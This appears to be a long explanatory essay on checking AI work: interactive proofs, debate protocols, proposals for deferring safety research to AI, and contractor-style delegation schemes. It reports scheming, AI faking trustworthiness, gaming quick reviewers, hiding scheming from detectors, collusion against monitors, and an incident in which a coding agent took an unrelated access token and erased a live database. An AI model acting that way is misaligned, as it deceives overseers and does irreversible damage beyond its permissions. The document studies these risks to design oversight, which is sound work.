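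*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) applies interactive proofs to checking that another computer ran a program correctly, without running it again. One of its examples is a project that sends radio recordings to volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial life, where a malicious volunteer could falsely report that a recording contained nothing. In earlier interactive proofs, the prover, which is the computer that must show its result is correct, had to do an impractical amount of work even if it was honest. In this protocol, first published in 2008, an ordinary efficient computer can serve as the honest prover, and the guarantee holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

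The two sides first write the computation as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The inputs are at the bottom, each layer uses numbers from the layer below, and the result is at the top. The prover runs the circuit and states the result. The verifier then turns this claim about the top layer into a claim about the layer below, and continues down to the inputs, which she already has.

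To test a whole layer at once, the protocol fits a polynomial through the values of its gates. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. If the prover has even one gate wrong, its polynomial therefore differs from the true one almost everywhere, and a single random point will probably expose the difference. Let *W<sub>i</sub>* be the polynomial for layer *i*, counting down from the top. This equation connects it to the layer below:

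*W<sub>i</sub>*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*b*,*c*</sub> [ add<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*,*b*,*c*) · (*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*b*) + *W*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*c*)) + mult<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*,*b*,*c*) · *W*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*b*) · *W*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*c*) ]

The sum covers every pair of gates *b* and *c* in the layer below. The term add<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if gate *z* adds the outputs of *b* and *c*, and 0 otherwise. The term mult<sub>*i*</sub> does the same for multiplication, so each gate's value comes from the two gates that feed it.

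The sum has too many terms for the verifier to add up, so she uses a procedure called sum-check. Suppose the prover has to add up *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *xy* + 3*y* over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The true total is 11, but the prover claims 12.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, with *x* left as a variable. The true answer is 5*x* + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To support its claim of 12, the prover sends 6*x* + 3.
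2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 63, whereas the true value is 53, so it now has to defend 63.
3. The verifier asks for *g*(10, *y*) with *y* left as a variable. The true answer is 20 + 13*y*. The prover sends 20 + 23*y*, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 63.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 181. She works out *g*(10, 7) herself, gets 111 and rejects the claim.

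The prover would have avoided detection only if one of the random values had been 0, the only value here at which a false formula gives the same result as the true one. The real protocol draws its random values from a very large set, so such a match is unlikely.

When the verifier applies sum-check to a layer of the circuit, she needs only two values of the polynomial for the layer below. The prover supplies them, and a further step combines them into a claim about a single point. She then repeats the procedure on that layer. *The GKR Protocol*, a set of notes, explains that at the bottom she checks the remaining claim directly against the inputs. A prover that gave a false result has to make another false claim at each layer to support the previous one, and the last false claim is about inputs the verifier can see.

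For a circuit with *S* gates, *d* layers and *n* inputs, the prover's time grows as a fixed power of *S*. The verifier's time grows in proportion to *n* times fixed powers of *d* and the logarithm of *S*. A circuit of a billion gates in 100 equal layers would need roughly 4,800 rounds of sum-check, or about 48 per layer, one for each binary digit needed to identify a pair of gates in that layer. The saving shrinks when a computation has many layers, as it does when each step depends on the one before. The circuit also needs a regular pattern with a short description, because reading a billion gates would take the verifier too long.

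In the payment example, the company could use such a proof to confirm that a rented computer had run the month-end report program correctly on the right data. The proof would not show that the agent had written the right program.

AI models can also learn to prove their answers to a verifier. Chen and colleagues describe work on such "self-proving" models by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum. For example, a model asked for the largest number that divides both 30 and 42 could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. Anyone can check that 6 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides 30 and 42 must also divide 6.

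The verifier is guaranteed to reject wrong answers from these models with high probability on every question, but a model only has to prove its right answers on most questions of the kind it trained for. If an update damages the model, customers will therefore see more answers without valid proofs, but they will not accept more wrong ones.

### Debate

The methods so far need a task that people can write out as arithmetic. Much delegated work depends on human judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is clear. Computer scientists treat such judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen and colleagues explain that the classic interactive proofs do not work for computations that consult an oracle. Some researchers therefore turned to a second AI system.

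Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge AI systems' answers. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about a customer's balance after about a million ledger entries. The judge asks Alice for the balance halfway through, and Bob picks the half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after twenty rounds, a single entry remains and the judge can do the sum herself. If Alice's final figure is wrong, Bob can always find a half that contains an error, provided Bob has also done the sums.

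An efficient judge who reads a written proof can settle problems in the class NP, where each correct "yes" has a short certificate, such as a finished timetable. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if she instead judges a debate between perfect debaters, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP, and it includes questions like whether the first player can force a win in many board games. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply, but a debate follows just one line of play, and a player who has a winning strategy will win it.

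The judge may also need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of debate called cross-examination, in which one debater writes down every step of a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find that step and three more to check it. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether debates between real language models would be as efficient.

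### Arguments that hide their flaws

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can build an argument with a flaw that neither side knows how to find. Beth Barnes described this serious problem in 2020, and researchers call such arguments obfuscated arguments.

For example, statistical tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its divisors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She splits her claim in two: no number in the lower half of the range of possible divisors divides it, and none in the upper half does. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but not which half contains a divisor. He has to guess, and one wrong guess moves the debate to a range where Alice's claim is true, so she wins even though her original claim was false.

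Leike replies that in this case people could learn how the statistical test works and accept it as evidence. Where no such explanation exists, he would discard the work. If an agent writes code that depends on a number being prime and can give no evidence that it is, the reviewer rejects the code, whether the agent was cheating or had a sound hunch. This keeps errors out, but the delegator also loses good work that the agent cannot justify.

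Later versions of debate try to save more of that work. Doubly-efficient debate, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, is for debaters with realistic computing power. The AI systems could go through a long contract and leave the human to judge one disputed passage. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the debaters may have to work through every part of the argument. If each claim rests on 99 smaller ones, there are 970,299 claims at the third level.

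*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different roles for the two debaters. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose she offers 100 subclaims, and Bob is sure that one is false but cannot tell which. In the original debate he would have to pick one and would usually be wrong. Here he can say that each has a 99% chance of being true. If Alice does not know where the flaw is either, she cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong.

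An honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when Bob's estimates are slightly off. If her argument depends on all 100 subclaims, his small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole, even when every subclaim is true. With an unstable argument, an honest Alice may fail to establish a true claim, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one. The researchers therefore require stability for debate to be useful but not for it to be safe.

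Li and colleagues describe other limits of the protocol. It guarantees good results on average over many questions, but not on each one. Bob's winning strategy may also depend in complicated ways on what Alice does, which makes it harder to train debaters to play well.

### Arguments with room for error

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 removes both of these limits for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob does not need to know which claim is false. He can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random for further debate.

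Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If she claims the support of two thirds of the papers, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers to lose her majority. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counts, so if she has no majority, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would remove her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out.

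Li and colleagues measure this with a number called fractional block sensitivity (ρ). Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1 in ρ. If the debate goes down *d* levels, his chance of catching a false claim is at least 1 in ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and the two sides can raise that chance by repeating the debate. The table shows this minimum for three levels, assuming the argument has the same form at each level.

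| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in one debate |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of 99 points must hold, and she claims 66 | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| At least half of 99 points must hold, and she claims 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 points must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

With the first kind of argument, about 300 debates would catch a false claim 99% of the time. The other two kinds would need hundreds of thousands or millions of debates. Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so a cleverer protocol could not do much better. If human judgement is available only through questions, any method needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions, even when Bob is honest and helps the judge.

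This is a problem for claims that a single fault can falsify. For example, one wrong rounding rule would falsify the claim that "the new program charges every customer correctly". The claim that a powerful AI system has every property people need to survive it is also of this kind. Wentworth's narrower argument was about such claims, and the theory of debate gives little help with them unless people can find a more robust argument. Sometimes they can. If the accounts department compares charges with bank records each night and refunds any difference, then "no customer will be out of pocket for more than a day" can be true even if the program has several faults.

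Chen and colleagues found a similar limit using a different method. They doubt debate's assumptions that the two AI systems are equally able, that both have proper incentives, and that one tells the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had themselves noted that debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues instead use a single prover and require that the result stay the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier in the most efficient version needs to spot-check on the order of 100 of them, however many the computation used. They suggest that people could make many tasks robust in this way, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer.

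They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

### What the guarantees leave out

All of these debate results assume that the judge gets the small questions right. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when she sometimes gets them wrong while AI systems are learning from her verdicts. In ordinary machine learning of this type, a few wrong labels cause roughly as many extra mistakes, but in debate they can cause many more. For any number *d* greater than 1, they constructed a problem on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if she errs in *k* rounds. These are worst cases, so they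 don't show how much harm a typical judge's errors would do.

They also point out that the honest side may have a winning strategy that no AI system can learn. In some of their examples, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The theory behind the 2018 result assumed perfect players who already knew how the judge would decide, so they had nothing to learn.

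A check also covers only the property it tests. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can argue honestly, within the rules, and still reveal information it should have kept private. At the payment company, an agent defending its refund code might quote real customers' records to the judge. Even if every statement were true and the judge reached the right verdict, the agent would still have leaked the records.

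Finally, someone has to say precisely what the work should achieve. For a matrix product, one equation is enough. The head of engineering asked for a program that charges customers exactly what the old one did. Suppose an agent delivers one with a complete proof that the two programs always charge the same amounts in the old currencies. If the old program had been overcharging customers in one country for fifteen years, the new one will too, even though the proof is correct.

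## The view that trust can be earned by the AI and extended in stages

No proof or test can settle some questions about the payment software, such as whether the company should have replaced the old program at all. People answer these by judgement, and it can take years to learn whether they judged well. Some researchers conclude that checking will never cover all the work people want from AI. They expect people to rely on AI systems whose work they cannot check, so they study how a system could earn trust and how people could extend it gradually.

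They mostly have in mind research on making AI safe. This research involves many hard judgements and may have to be done quickly, and some mistakes would be irreversible.

### How checking runs out

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says that a developer has "passed the buck" to AI once agents do most of its AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. This could happen while people still formally have the final say. Clymer imagines someone overseeing AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. Each day's work would take one full-time employee about twenty years. The overseer can still approve each release, but her approval is a formality because she would not notice if the agents invented their safety results.

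Hiring more reviewers would not always help. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt points out that experts may need many months or years to judge a multi-year project of messy conceptual reasoning. A company that waited for them would fall behind its rivals. Greenblatt also expects control to become infeasible once AI systems are capable enough. Control means monitoring and restrictions that would hold even if the AI were trying to get around them.

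### What Greenblatt asks of an AI system

Greenblatt uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building better successors, dealing with outside dangers such as another company's unsafe AI, and making strategic decisions. People would keep the power to correct the systems and shut them down, and would decide long-term questions such as how to govern the world. Before deferring fully, a company could defer on some tasks and keep checking others, or let AI do the research while people make the strategic choices.

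Besides technical skill, the systems would need to foresee safety problems, make progress on confusing philosophical questions, and reason well without quick feedback on whether they are right. They would also have to stay reliable at a huge scale. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months, mostly without human intervention, at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do more than twelve years of work in three months.

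Greenblatt's target for the AI is roughly the ability and judgement of the best human safety researchers. He thinks these researchers probably reason well enough, even though they disagree strongly with one another. He names four people whose reasoning would be good enough, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the AI companies. A poor choice among their approaches might make the work several times slower, but he doubts that it would greatly increase the danger if the AI had a moderate amount of time.

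Greenblatt mostly sets aside scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. He assumes developers have ruled it out by other means, though he says avoiding it is a large part of the difficulty. If developers carry on as they are, he thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from systems that are not wise, competent or well-intentioned enough than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, he thinks scheming would account for most of the remaining risk.

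### Why he would defer to weaker systems

Greenblatt would defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, rather than wait for the most capable ones available, because he expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee during training. People would also have a better chance of recovering from a mistake with a weaker system.

Waiting for a stronger AI system would save less time than its speed suggests. Suppose people need three months to prepare for deference, and the AI then does work that would take a person 20 months. A system that works 20 times as fast as a person would finish the work in a month, for a total of four months. A system that works 500 times as fast would finish it in just over a day, but the total would still be just over three months. The weaker system can also study whether to hand over to a stronger one,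 and can spend far more working time on that question than people could.

Greenblatt says that deference would look substantially less attractive if the job required learning from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. A system that could learn that efficiently might quickly become far more capable than any person, because it could learn from much more material. He guesses that the job does not require such efficiency, but he is not confident.

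### The basin and the tax

The first systems would not have to be perfect if they improved their successors. The hope is that they would be in what Greenblatt calls a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning they are good enough to make the next generation more trustworthy, wiser and more competent without causing a catastrophe. In an older version of the idea, an AI that accepts correction would help people make it accept correction more reliably. Greenblatt's version also requires good judgement, since a well-meaning system could still build a dangerous successor by mistake. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

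Staying in the basin takes effort that could otherwise go into making the AI more capable. Greenblatt calls this the "deference-goodness tax" and measures it relative to the effort spent on capability. Suppose a company and its rival have equal resources and would each need two months to reach the next level of capability. At a tax of 50%, the company needs three months and loses one month of its lead. If staying in the basin takes ten times as much effort as the capability work, the company needs 22 months.

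He thinks the tax could range from negligible to more than tenfold. He expects it to fall eventually, partly because AI will make research labour plentiful, and he thinks extra labour, relative to extra computing power, helps safety work more than it helps capability work. The systems could also gain time by negotiating with competitors or giving them better safety methods.

Greenblatt thinks that if the first systems are good enough, they have a high chance (">90%?") of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This figure doesn't include the chance that the first systems are good enough. If that chance were 50%, and failure were certain otherwise, a 90% figure would mean only a 45% chance of success overall.

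He also warns that deferring to AI in a rush poses "huge risks" and that getting more time would be highly preferable. He expects the necessary testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months, because it depends on human judgement that AI cannot easily speed up. He thinks it would be much easier with a few years. He supports deferring in a rush only where people cannot get more time and the alternatives look worse.

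### How he would test them

Greenblatt proposes several tests, each of which covers part of what matters. Developers could remove a field such as string theory from a model's training material and see how well the model develops it from an early stage, since physicists can judge the results. They could give the model real safety work, question it closely on narrow problems, or see whether it cheats when given an easy opportunity. They could also test whether it reaches or improves on research groups' unpublished findings, which it could not have seen in training.

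He also suggests testing a model on forecasting, a task it hasn't been trained to do. Given a large budget, a good system might train a copy of itself for the task, notice how the practice questions differ from the real ones, and combine several methods. Developers could compare its forecasts with what happened, and would also learn whether it applies its full ability to an unfamiliar job.

A trial run could be quite long. If the AI would have five months to work after people defer to it, a one-month trial would be a fifth as long as the real job. At 50 times human speed, that month would contain about four years of work at human speed. Judging the work would be harder, and might take people years.

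Greenblatt therefore wants to measure how far good behaviour carries over from work people can judge to work they cannot. For example, developers could train coding agents using reviewers who have ten minutes for each job, then give the agents new jobs and have experts spend a day reviewing each one. If the experts find many faults that the quick reviewers would have missed, the agents have learned to satisfy quick reviewers. Developers could repeat this with longer jobs and better reviewers. If the agents' behaviour hardly depended on the quality of review, that would be some evidence about how they would behave on jobs that nobody can review properly. He doesn't expect the results to be this clear, and the tests would provide little evidence about a system that knew about them and was scheming.

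### Clymer's small steps

Clymer (2025) thinks a developer should hand work over to an AI if it is more capable than the people it would replace at everything the job involves, and at least as likely as they are to stay as safe as it looks. The comparison with people matters because human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve things they have not read. He thinks ability will be easier to test than safety. For example, developers could remove a year of safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results.

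A few months of tests cannot directly cover decades of work, so Clymer proposes increasing the length of the work gradually. Suppose developers have an AI that does what a particular researcher would do in three months. Several copies work together to build and check a version that matches six months of her work, and that version builds one that matches a year. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. People could not have checked the last system directly, but each system in the chain only has to check one slightly more capable than itself.

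Clymer argues that behaviour is unlikely to change drastically over such a small step unless the AI has been faking. If he is right, people mainly have to make sure that the early systems are not faking, and those systems can do the same for their successors. One reader replied with the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and makes terrible decisions. His kindness was real, but the new job required skills that his old life had not tested. Clymer answered that developers would have to show separately that the AI was as skilled as top human experts.

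Another critic doubted that several copies could do in three months what one researcher does in six, because some tasks have to be done one after another. The critic also said that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this approach without success. Clymer said he had used the scheme only to illustrate how safety might survive several handovers, and that he expected AI systems to find more efficient schemes.

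### Whether errors build up

Small failure rates add up over generations, as they do over the decisions in a long job. If every generation has a 95% chance of passing on what makes it trustworthy, and a failure is permanent, the chance that the system is still trustworthy after 20 generations is about 36%. Small steps are therefore not enough unless later systems can repair what earlier ones got wrong.

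Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A small push moves the ball, which then rolls back, but a hard enough push sends it over the edge. Some simple arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose each generation adds one unit of drift away from what people intended, and corrects a share *c* of the drift it inherited. If *d<sub>n</sub>* is the drift after *n* generations, then

*d*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = (1 − *c*)*d<sub>n</sub>* + 1

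| Share of inherited drift corrected | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With any steady correction, drift levels off at 1/*c* units. But suppose a system stops correcting itself once it has drifted more than five units. With 50% correction, drift never exceeds two units, but with 10% it passes five in the seventh generation and is no longer corrected after that. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

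Greenblatt raises a related concern that if the quality of deference is hard to evaluate, the systems themselves may not know how much effort to spend on improving it. Clymer also worries that a single idea, such as a persuasive philosophical argument, could change the values of a whole population of identical copies, which is another reason he prefers a varied group.

Clymer admits he does not know whether the ball-in-a-bowl picture is right, but argues that AI systems could investigate it as well as people could, so passing the buck would still be the safer choice. This supports his claim that AI systems would be safer than human overseers, but it does not assure us that either would succeed. Mathematicians have also studied whether a system can prove that its successor is trustworthy, and their results show how hard it is to formalize such a chain of trust.

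### Judges who reward agreement

The first system in the chain still has to learn from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of such plans, illustrated this problem to Clymer with an example about Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. Suppose that in 2020 the foundation wanted an AI that would tell it honestly if its belief in "AGI in 2050" was groundless. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. The AI can learn only from the foundation's own writing. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest for critics of its views, the judges give the prize to someone who says AI is even less dangerous than they thought. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could train an AI on those judges' approval and get better opinions than theirs.

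Other readers objected that this was unfair to the foundation. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra had given 2050 as roughly the middle of a wide range, with a 15% chance of such AI before 2036. But training on approval can pass on any judges' mistakes, so the problem does not depend on the foundation's views.

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer replies that developers could reward the way an AI forms its opinions instead of the opinions themselves. Graders would check whether the AI changes its mind for good reasons and notices what it does not know. They would use questions they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether to legalise guns. Developers could train several AI advisers under slightly different conditions and let them debate. They could also withhold everything written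 after 2020 and see whether the advisers predict later events and discoveries.

This would answer Yudkowsky's example if good habits of reasoning carried over from student loans to the dangers of AI. Clymer accepts that they might not. An AI whose real aim was approval could reason carefully about loans and still tell politicians what they wanted to hear about the minimum wage. His method therefore works only if the AI is already making a reasonably honest effort and keeps doing so as its research gets harder. He also accepts that some of the graders' biases will survive, but thinks the method succeeds if the advisers reach better conclusions than people would without them.

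### Using one kind of research to reach another

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, which offers a way to start with work where judges are less likely to fool themselves. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Normal science tests ideas with experiments or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. Experiments and formal methods don't help much in conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, so people have to rely on thinking about it. Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress in this kind of research.

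Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science on this definition because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Much safety research also works this way. A researcher who says that a training method makes models cheat less can measure how often they cheat.

Carlsmith wants to automate this testable research first and use it to make conceptual work easier to trust. AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on ways of checking AI work and the systems that produce it. They could test methods like debate, study how models behave on unfamiliar tasks, and look for ways to detect scheming. People who could not judge a philosophical argument about AI might then have good evidence about the system that wrote it.

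For example, suppose people can mark easy and moderately hard physics problems but not very hard ones. They can train a model on the easy ones and see whether it also does well on the moderately hard ones. If it does, they have some reason to expect good answers to the very hard ones. One reader pointed out that the model may instead have learned to give answers that look good to people. Such answers would earn the same marks on the first two levels but fail on the third. Telling the two cases apart may require knowing the answers to the very hard problems by some other means.

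People may also be unable to tell when a system has left something out. They can often confirm an AI reviewer's report that a paper is missing an important idea, but they may have no way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that companies face the same difficulty in other research, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But he warns that they may solve it too late, after building much more powerful systems, and that mistakes in safety research can do far more harm than a failed experiment.

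His plan allows people to stay in the process after AI reaches expert level. AI systems could carry on with the research while people review it and step in only when they see a problem. This middle stage between approving every step and deferring fully would last as long as people could still recognise problems.

### Needing trust before the evidence for it

People want AI to help with safety research because they cannot do or judge enough of it themselves, but they have to judge the AI before accepting its help. One of Clymer's strategies shows this circularity. Developers would build an adviser and ask it whether they should trust it. A trustworthy adviser would give a useful answer, but an untrustworthy one may also say yes. Clymer notes that even with an honest adviser, developers would not know which questions it ought to consider.

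He suggests that a separate system study the decision under close human supervision. Developers would log everything the system did and ask it to set out its argument in small parts that people could check one at a time. A reviewer might ask whether it had considered a certain objection, and it would direct her to where it had. After many such questions, she might conclude that her own team could not have done much better with several more years. Developers would also plant sabotage in the logs and see whether their monitors found it.

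This reduces what people must take on trust, because they can supervise one investigation more closely than all the work that would follow. It does not remove the problem, because some research can't be divided into parts that make sense separately, and a reviewer can ask only about objections that occur to her. Another reader asked what developers would do if they caught a system scheming, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide its scheming better. A different reader suggested using the detector only to choose between training methods, and never training a model to pass it. That would reduce the pressure on models to fool the detector, though repeatedly choosing methods by its results would still create some.

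### Relying on the conditions of the work

Employers rarely know their employees' deepest values. They delegate partly because employees want to keep their jobs and reputations, colleagues would notice serious wrongdoing, and nobody can empty the company's account alone. Similarly, the decision to delegate to an AI may depend less on proof that it is aligned than on the conditions in which it works.

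Clymer makes two arguments of this kind. First, developers could arrange the work so that several AI systems would have to misbehave at about the same time to do harm. Each system would test the others with fake attacks that they could not tell from real ones, so a monitor that stopped doing its job would soon be caught. He compares this to Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship in Romania, which lasted for years although most people hated him, because overthrowing him required them to act together. Second, developers could promise AI systems a share in the benefits of their work and pay them for reporting others. This would work only if the systems believed the promise, wanted the rewards and did not all share the same goals.

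Clymer regards both as extra layers of protection and would much rather rely on alignment. Very similar systems might predict when others would stay silent and then act together without communicating. Greenblatt adds that arrangements based mostly on control do not seem to work for full deference, because the AI would be deciding the overall strategy. Other systems can stop an agent from stealing a password, but that does not make its strategy wise. In the payment example, requiring two engineers to approve the switch to the new program protects the company even if the agent has bad aims, but much less so if the company also lets the agent decide which countries to expand into and how much risk to take.

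### No agreed test of readiness

Even if a company accepts all these arguments, researchers have no agreed test for when an AI system is ready, so two companies could see the same results and make opposite decisions. Clymer says the AI should be more capable and trustworthy than the people it replaces. Greenblatt suggests aiming for the level of top human experts, but says that nobody really knows what level would be enough. He was also "very uncertain" how to estimate the chance that deference would go well.

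The decision also depends on the alternatives. If Greenblatt knew that people would have to defer to the AI by a certain date, he would compare what another month of human preparation would add with what the AI could do with that month. The less time people have, the lower the standard they might accept, so in an emergency they might lower one they had set earlier. In an extreme case, he thinks it could make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming.

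Commercial pressure will produce some of the necessary qualities, because customers want AI that does difficult work well. Greenblatt sees less commercial reason to develop good judgement on questions that nobody can quickly settle, and a company may have reasons to avoid it. An honest and perceptive AI might tell staff that their employer is being reckless, and the employer could respond by training it not to. The company might also ignore advice to slow down. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance with no takeover risk.

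## The view that AI can be managed as human contractors are

Some people think AI agents mostly need an adapted version of the arrangements companies use with human contractors. A company that hires a builder or an accountant does not know why the contractor makes each decision or what he does when the client is away. Companies have still handed over difficult work for centuries, because contracts, inspections, staged payments and courts make up for much of what the client cannot see.

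Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026) that much of the resistance to delegating work to AI is a moral panic. He says managers should manage AI as they would staff or suppliers: specify the result, give only the authority the job needs, monitor progress, verify the output and remain accountable for it.

His cautionary examples involve people. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after one of its traders, Nick Leeson, hid the losses from his unauthorised trading. He could do this because he effectively ran both the trading and the back office that recorded it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. The inquiry found that managers had not understood the work, separated the duties or acted on warnings; it did not blame delegation. An agent that writes both the refund code and its only tests is in much the same position as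 Leeson.

Spinellis would delegate tasks that are bounded, observable and reversible, and that have objective checks. He would not delegate irreversible financial transactions, or important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess. Wentworth would agree with that last rule. The main difference is that Spinellis is thinking of ordinary business, where somebody can usually assess the work, while Wentworth is thinking of research that perhaps nobody can assess.

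### Sorting and splitting the work

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn this kind of advice into a detailed scheme for delegation from people to AI agents, between agents, and from agents to people. They start by sorting tasks by eleven properties. Five are complexity, duration, cost, the resources a task needs and the rules it must obey. The other six matter more in deciding how much freedom a delegate should get.

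| Property | Meaning | Example from the payment software |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | How easily someone can check the result | Charges in the old currencies are easy to check, but whether the code will be easy to maintain is not |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the effects | Engineers can delete a draft, but not an email to every customer |
| Criticality | How much harm a failure would do | A wrong charge matters more than a misplaced logo |
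| Uncertainty | How unclear the conditions or the chance of success are | Nobody may know how banks in a new country treat repeated charges |
| Contextuality | How much background, including private data, the delegate needs | Refunds need customer records, but currency symbols do not |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference | The wording of an invoice is partly a matter of taste, but the total is not |

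The central rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that the delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If a part is too subjective, costly or complex to check, she splits it again until she can check each piece with an available method, such as a test or a formal proof. For example, "build a refund system" is too vague, but it could be split into "never refund more than the customer paid", "refund in the currency of the original payment" and "send the accounts department the same total as the bank".

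This rule gives the delegator a reason to find out before work begins what she will be able to judge. But pieces that pass their individual checks can still fail when combined, as the single-currency database and the refund code would once customers moved abroad. Some questions, such as whether replacing the old program was sensible, also stay hard to verify however finely she divides them. Tomašev and colleagues propose outside auditors and dispute panels for such work, so their scheme would sometimes rely on judgement too.

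### Limited permissions and monitoring

In the scheme, an agent's authority depends on its track record. An agent with a short track record works under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a good record works with little intervention. For risky tasks, an agent gets access only when it needs it and only until the task ends. If it delegates part of the work to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions that part requires. A sudden fall in its reputation, or a warning from the monitoring software, cancels its credentials and those of the agents it has delegated work to.

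*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident that such limits are meant to prevent. In April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. When the agent hit a credentials problem, it took a cloud access token from a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the company's live database. A token that worked only on the test systems would have prevented this, whatever the agent was trying to do.

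The two sides also agree, before the job starts, on how it will be monitored. The delegator may check only the results, or also follow the process through regular reports and records of each step. Following the process takes more resources, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential for long or critical jobs. They also suggest making approval harder when the stakes rise, for example by asking the reviewer to justify her decision. If she gets too many requests, she may start approving them without thinking.

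### Payment, deposits and disputes

An automatic program holds the delegator's payment in escrow until the work passes. The delegate also puts down a deposit. The work then counts as successful unless the delegator objects within a set period, and she must put down a matching deposit to do so. If automatic checks cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the program pays out or withholds the money accordingly. An error found after the period ends still lowers the delegate's reputation.

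The deposit needed to deter a delegate from skipping work depends on how likely the delegator is to notice. Suppose a delegate could save $2,000 by skipping some tests, and the delegator has a 10% chance of noticing in time. Skipping them is profitable unless the delegate stands to lose more than $20,000. If the chance of noticing is 50%, that threshold falls to $4,000. In general, the amount at risk must exceed *s*/*p*, where *s* is the saving and *p* is the chance of being caught. Deposits therefore make good checks more effective but cannot replace them. If a mistake first appears after the dispute period, the delegate loses only its reputation.

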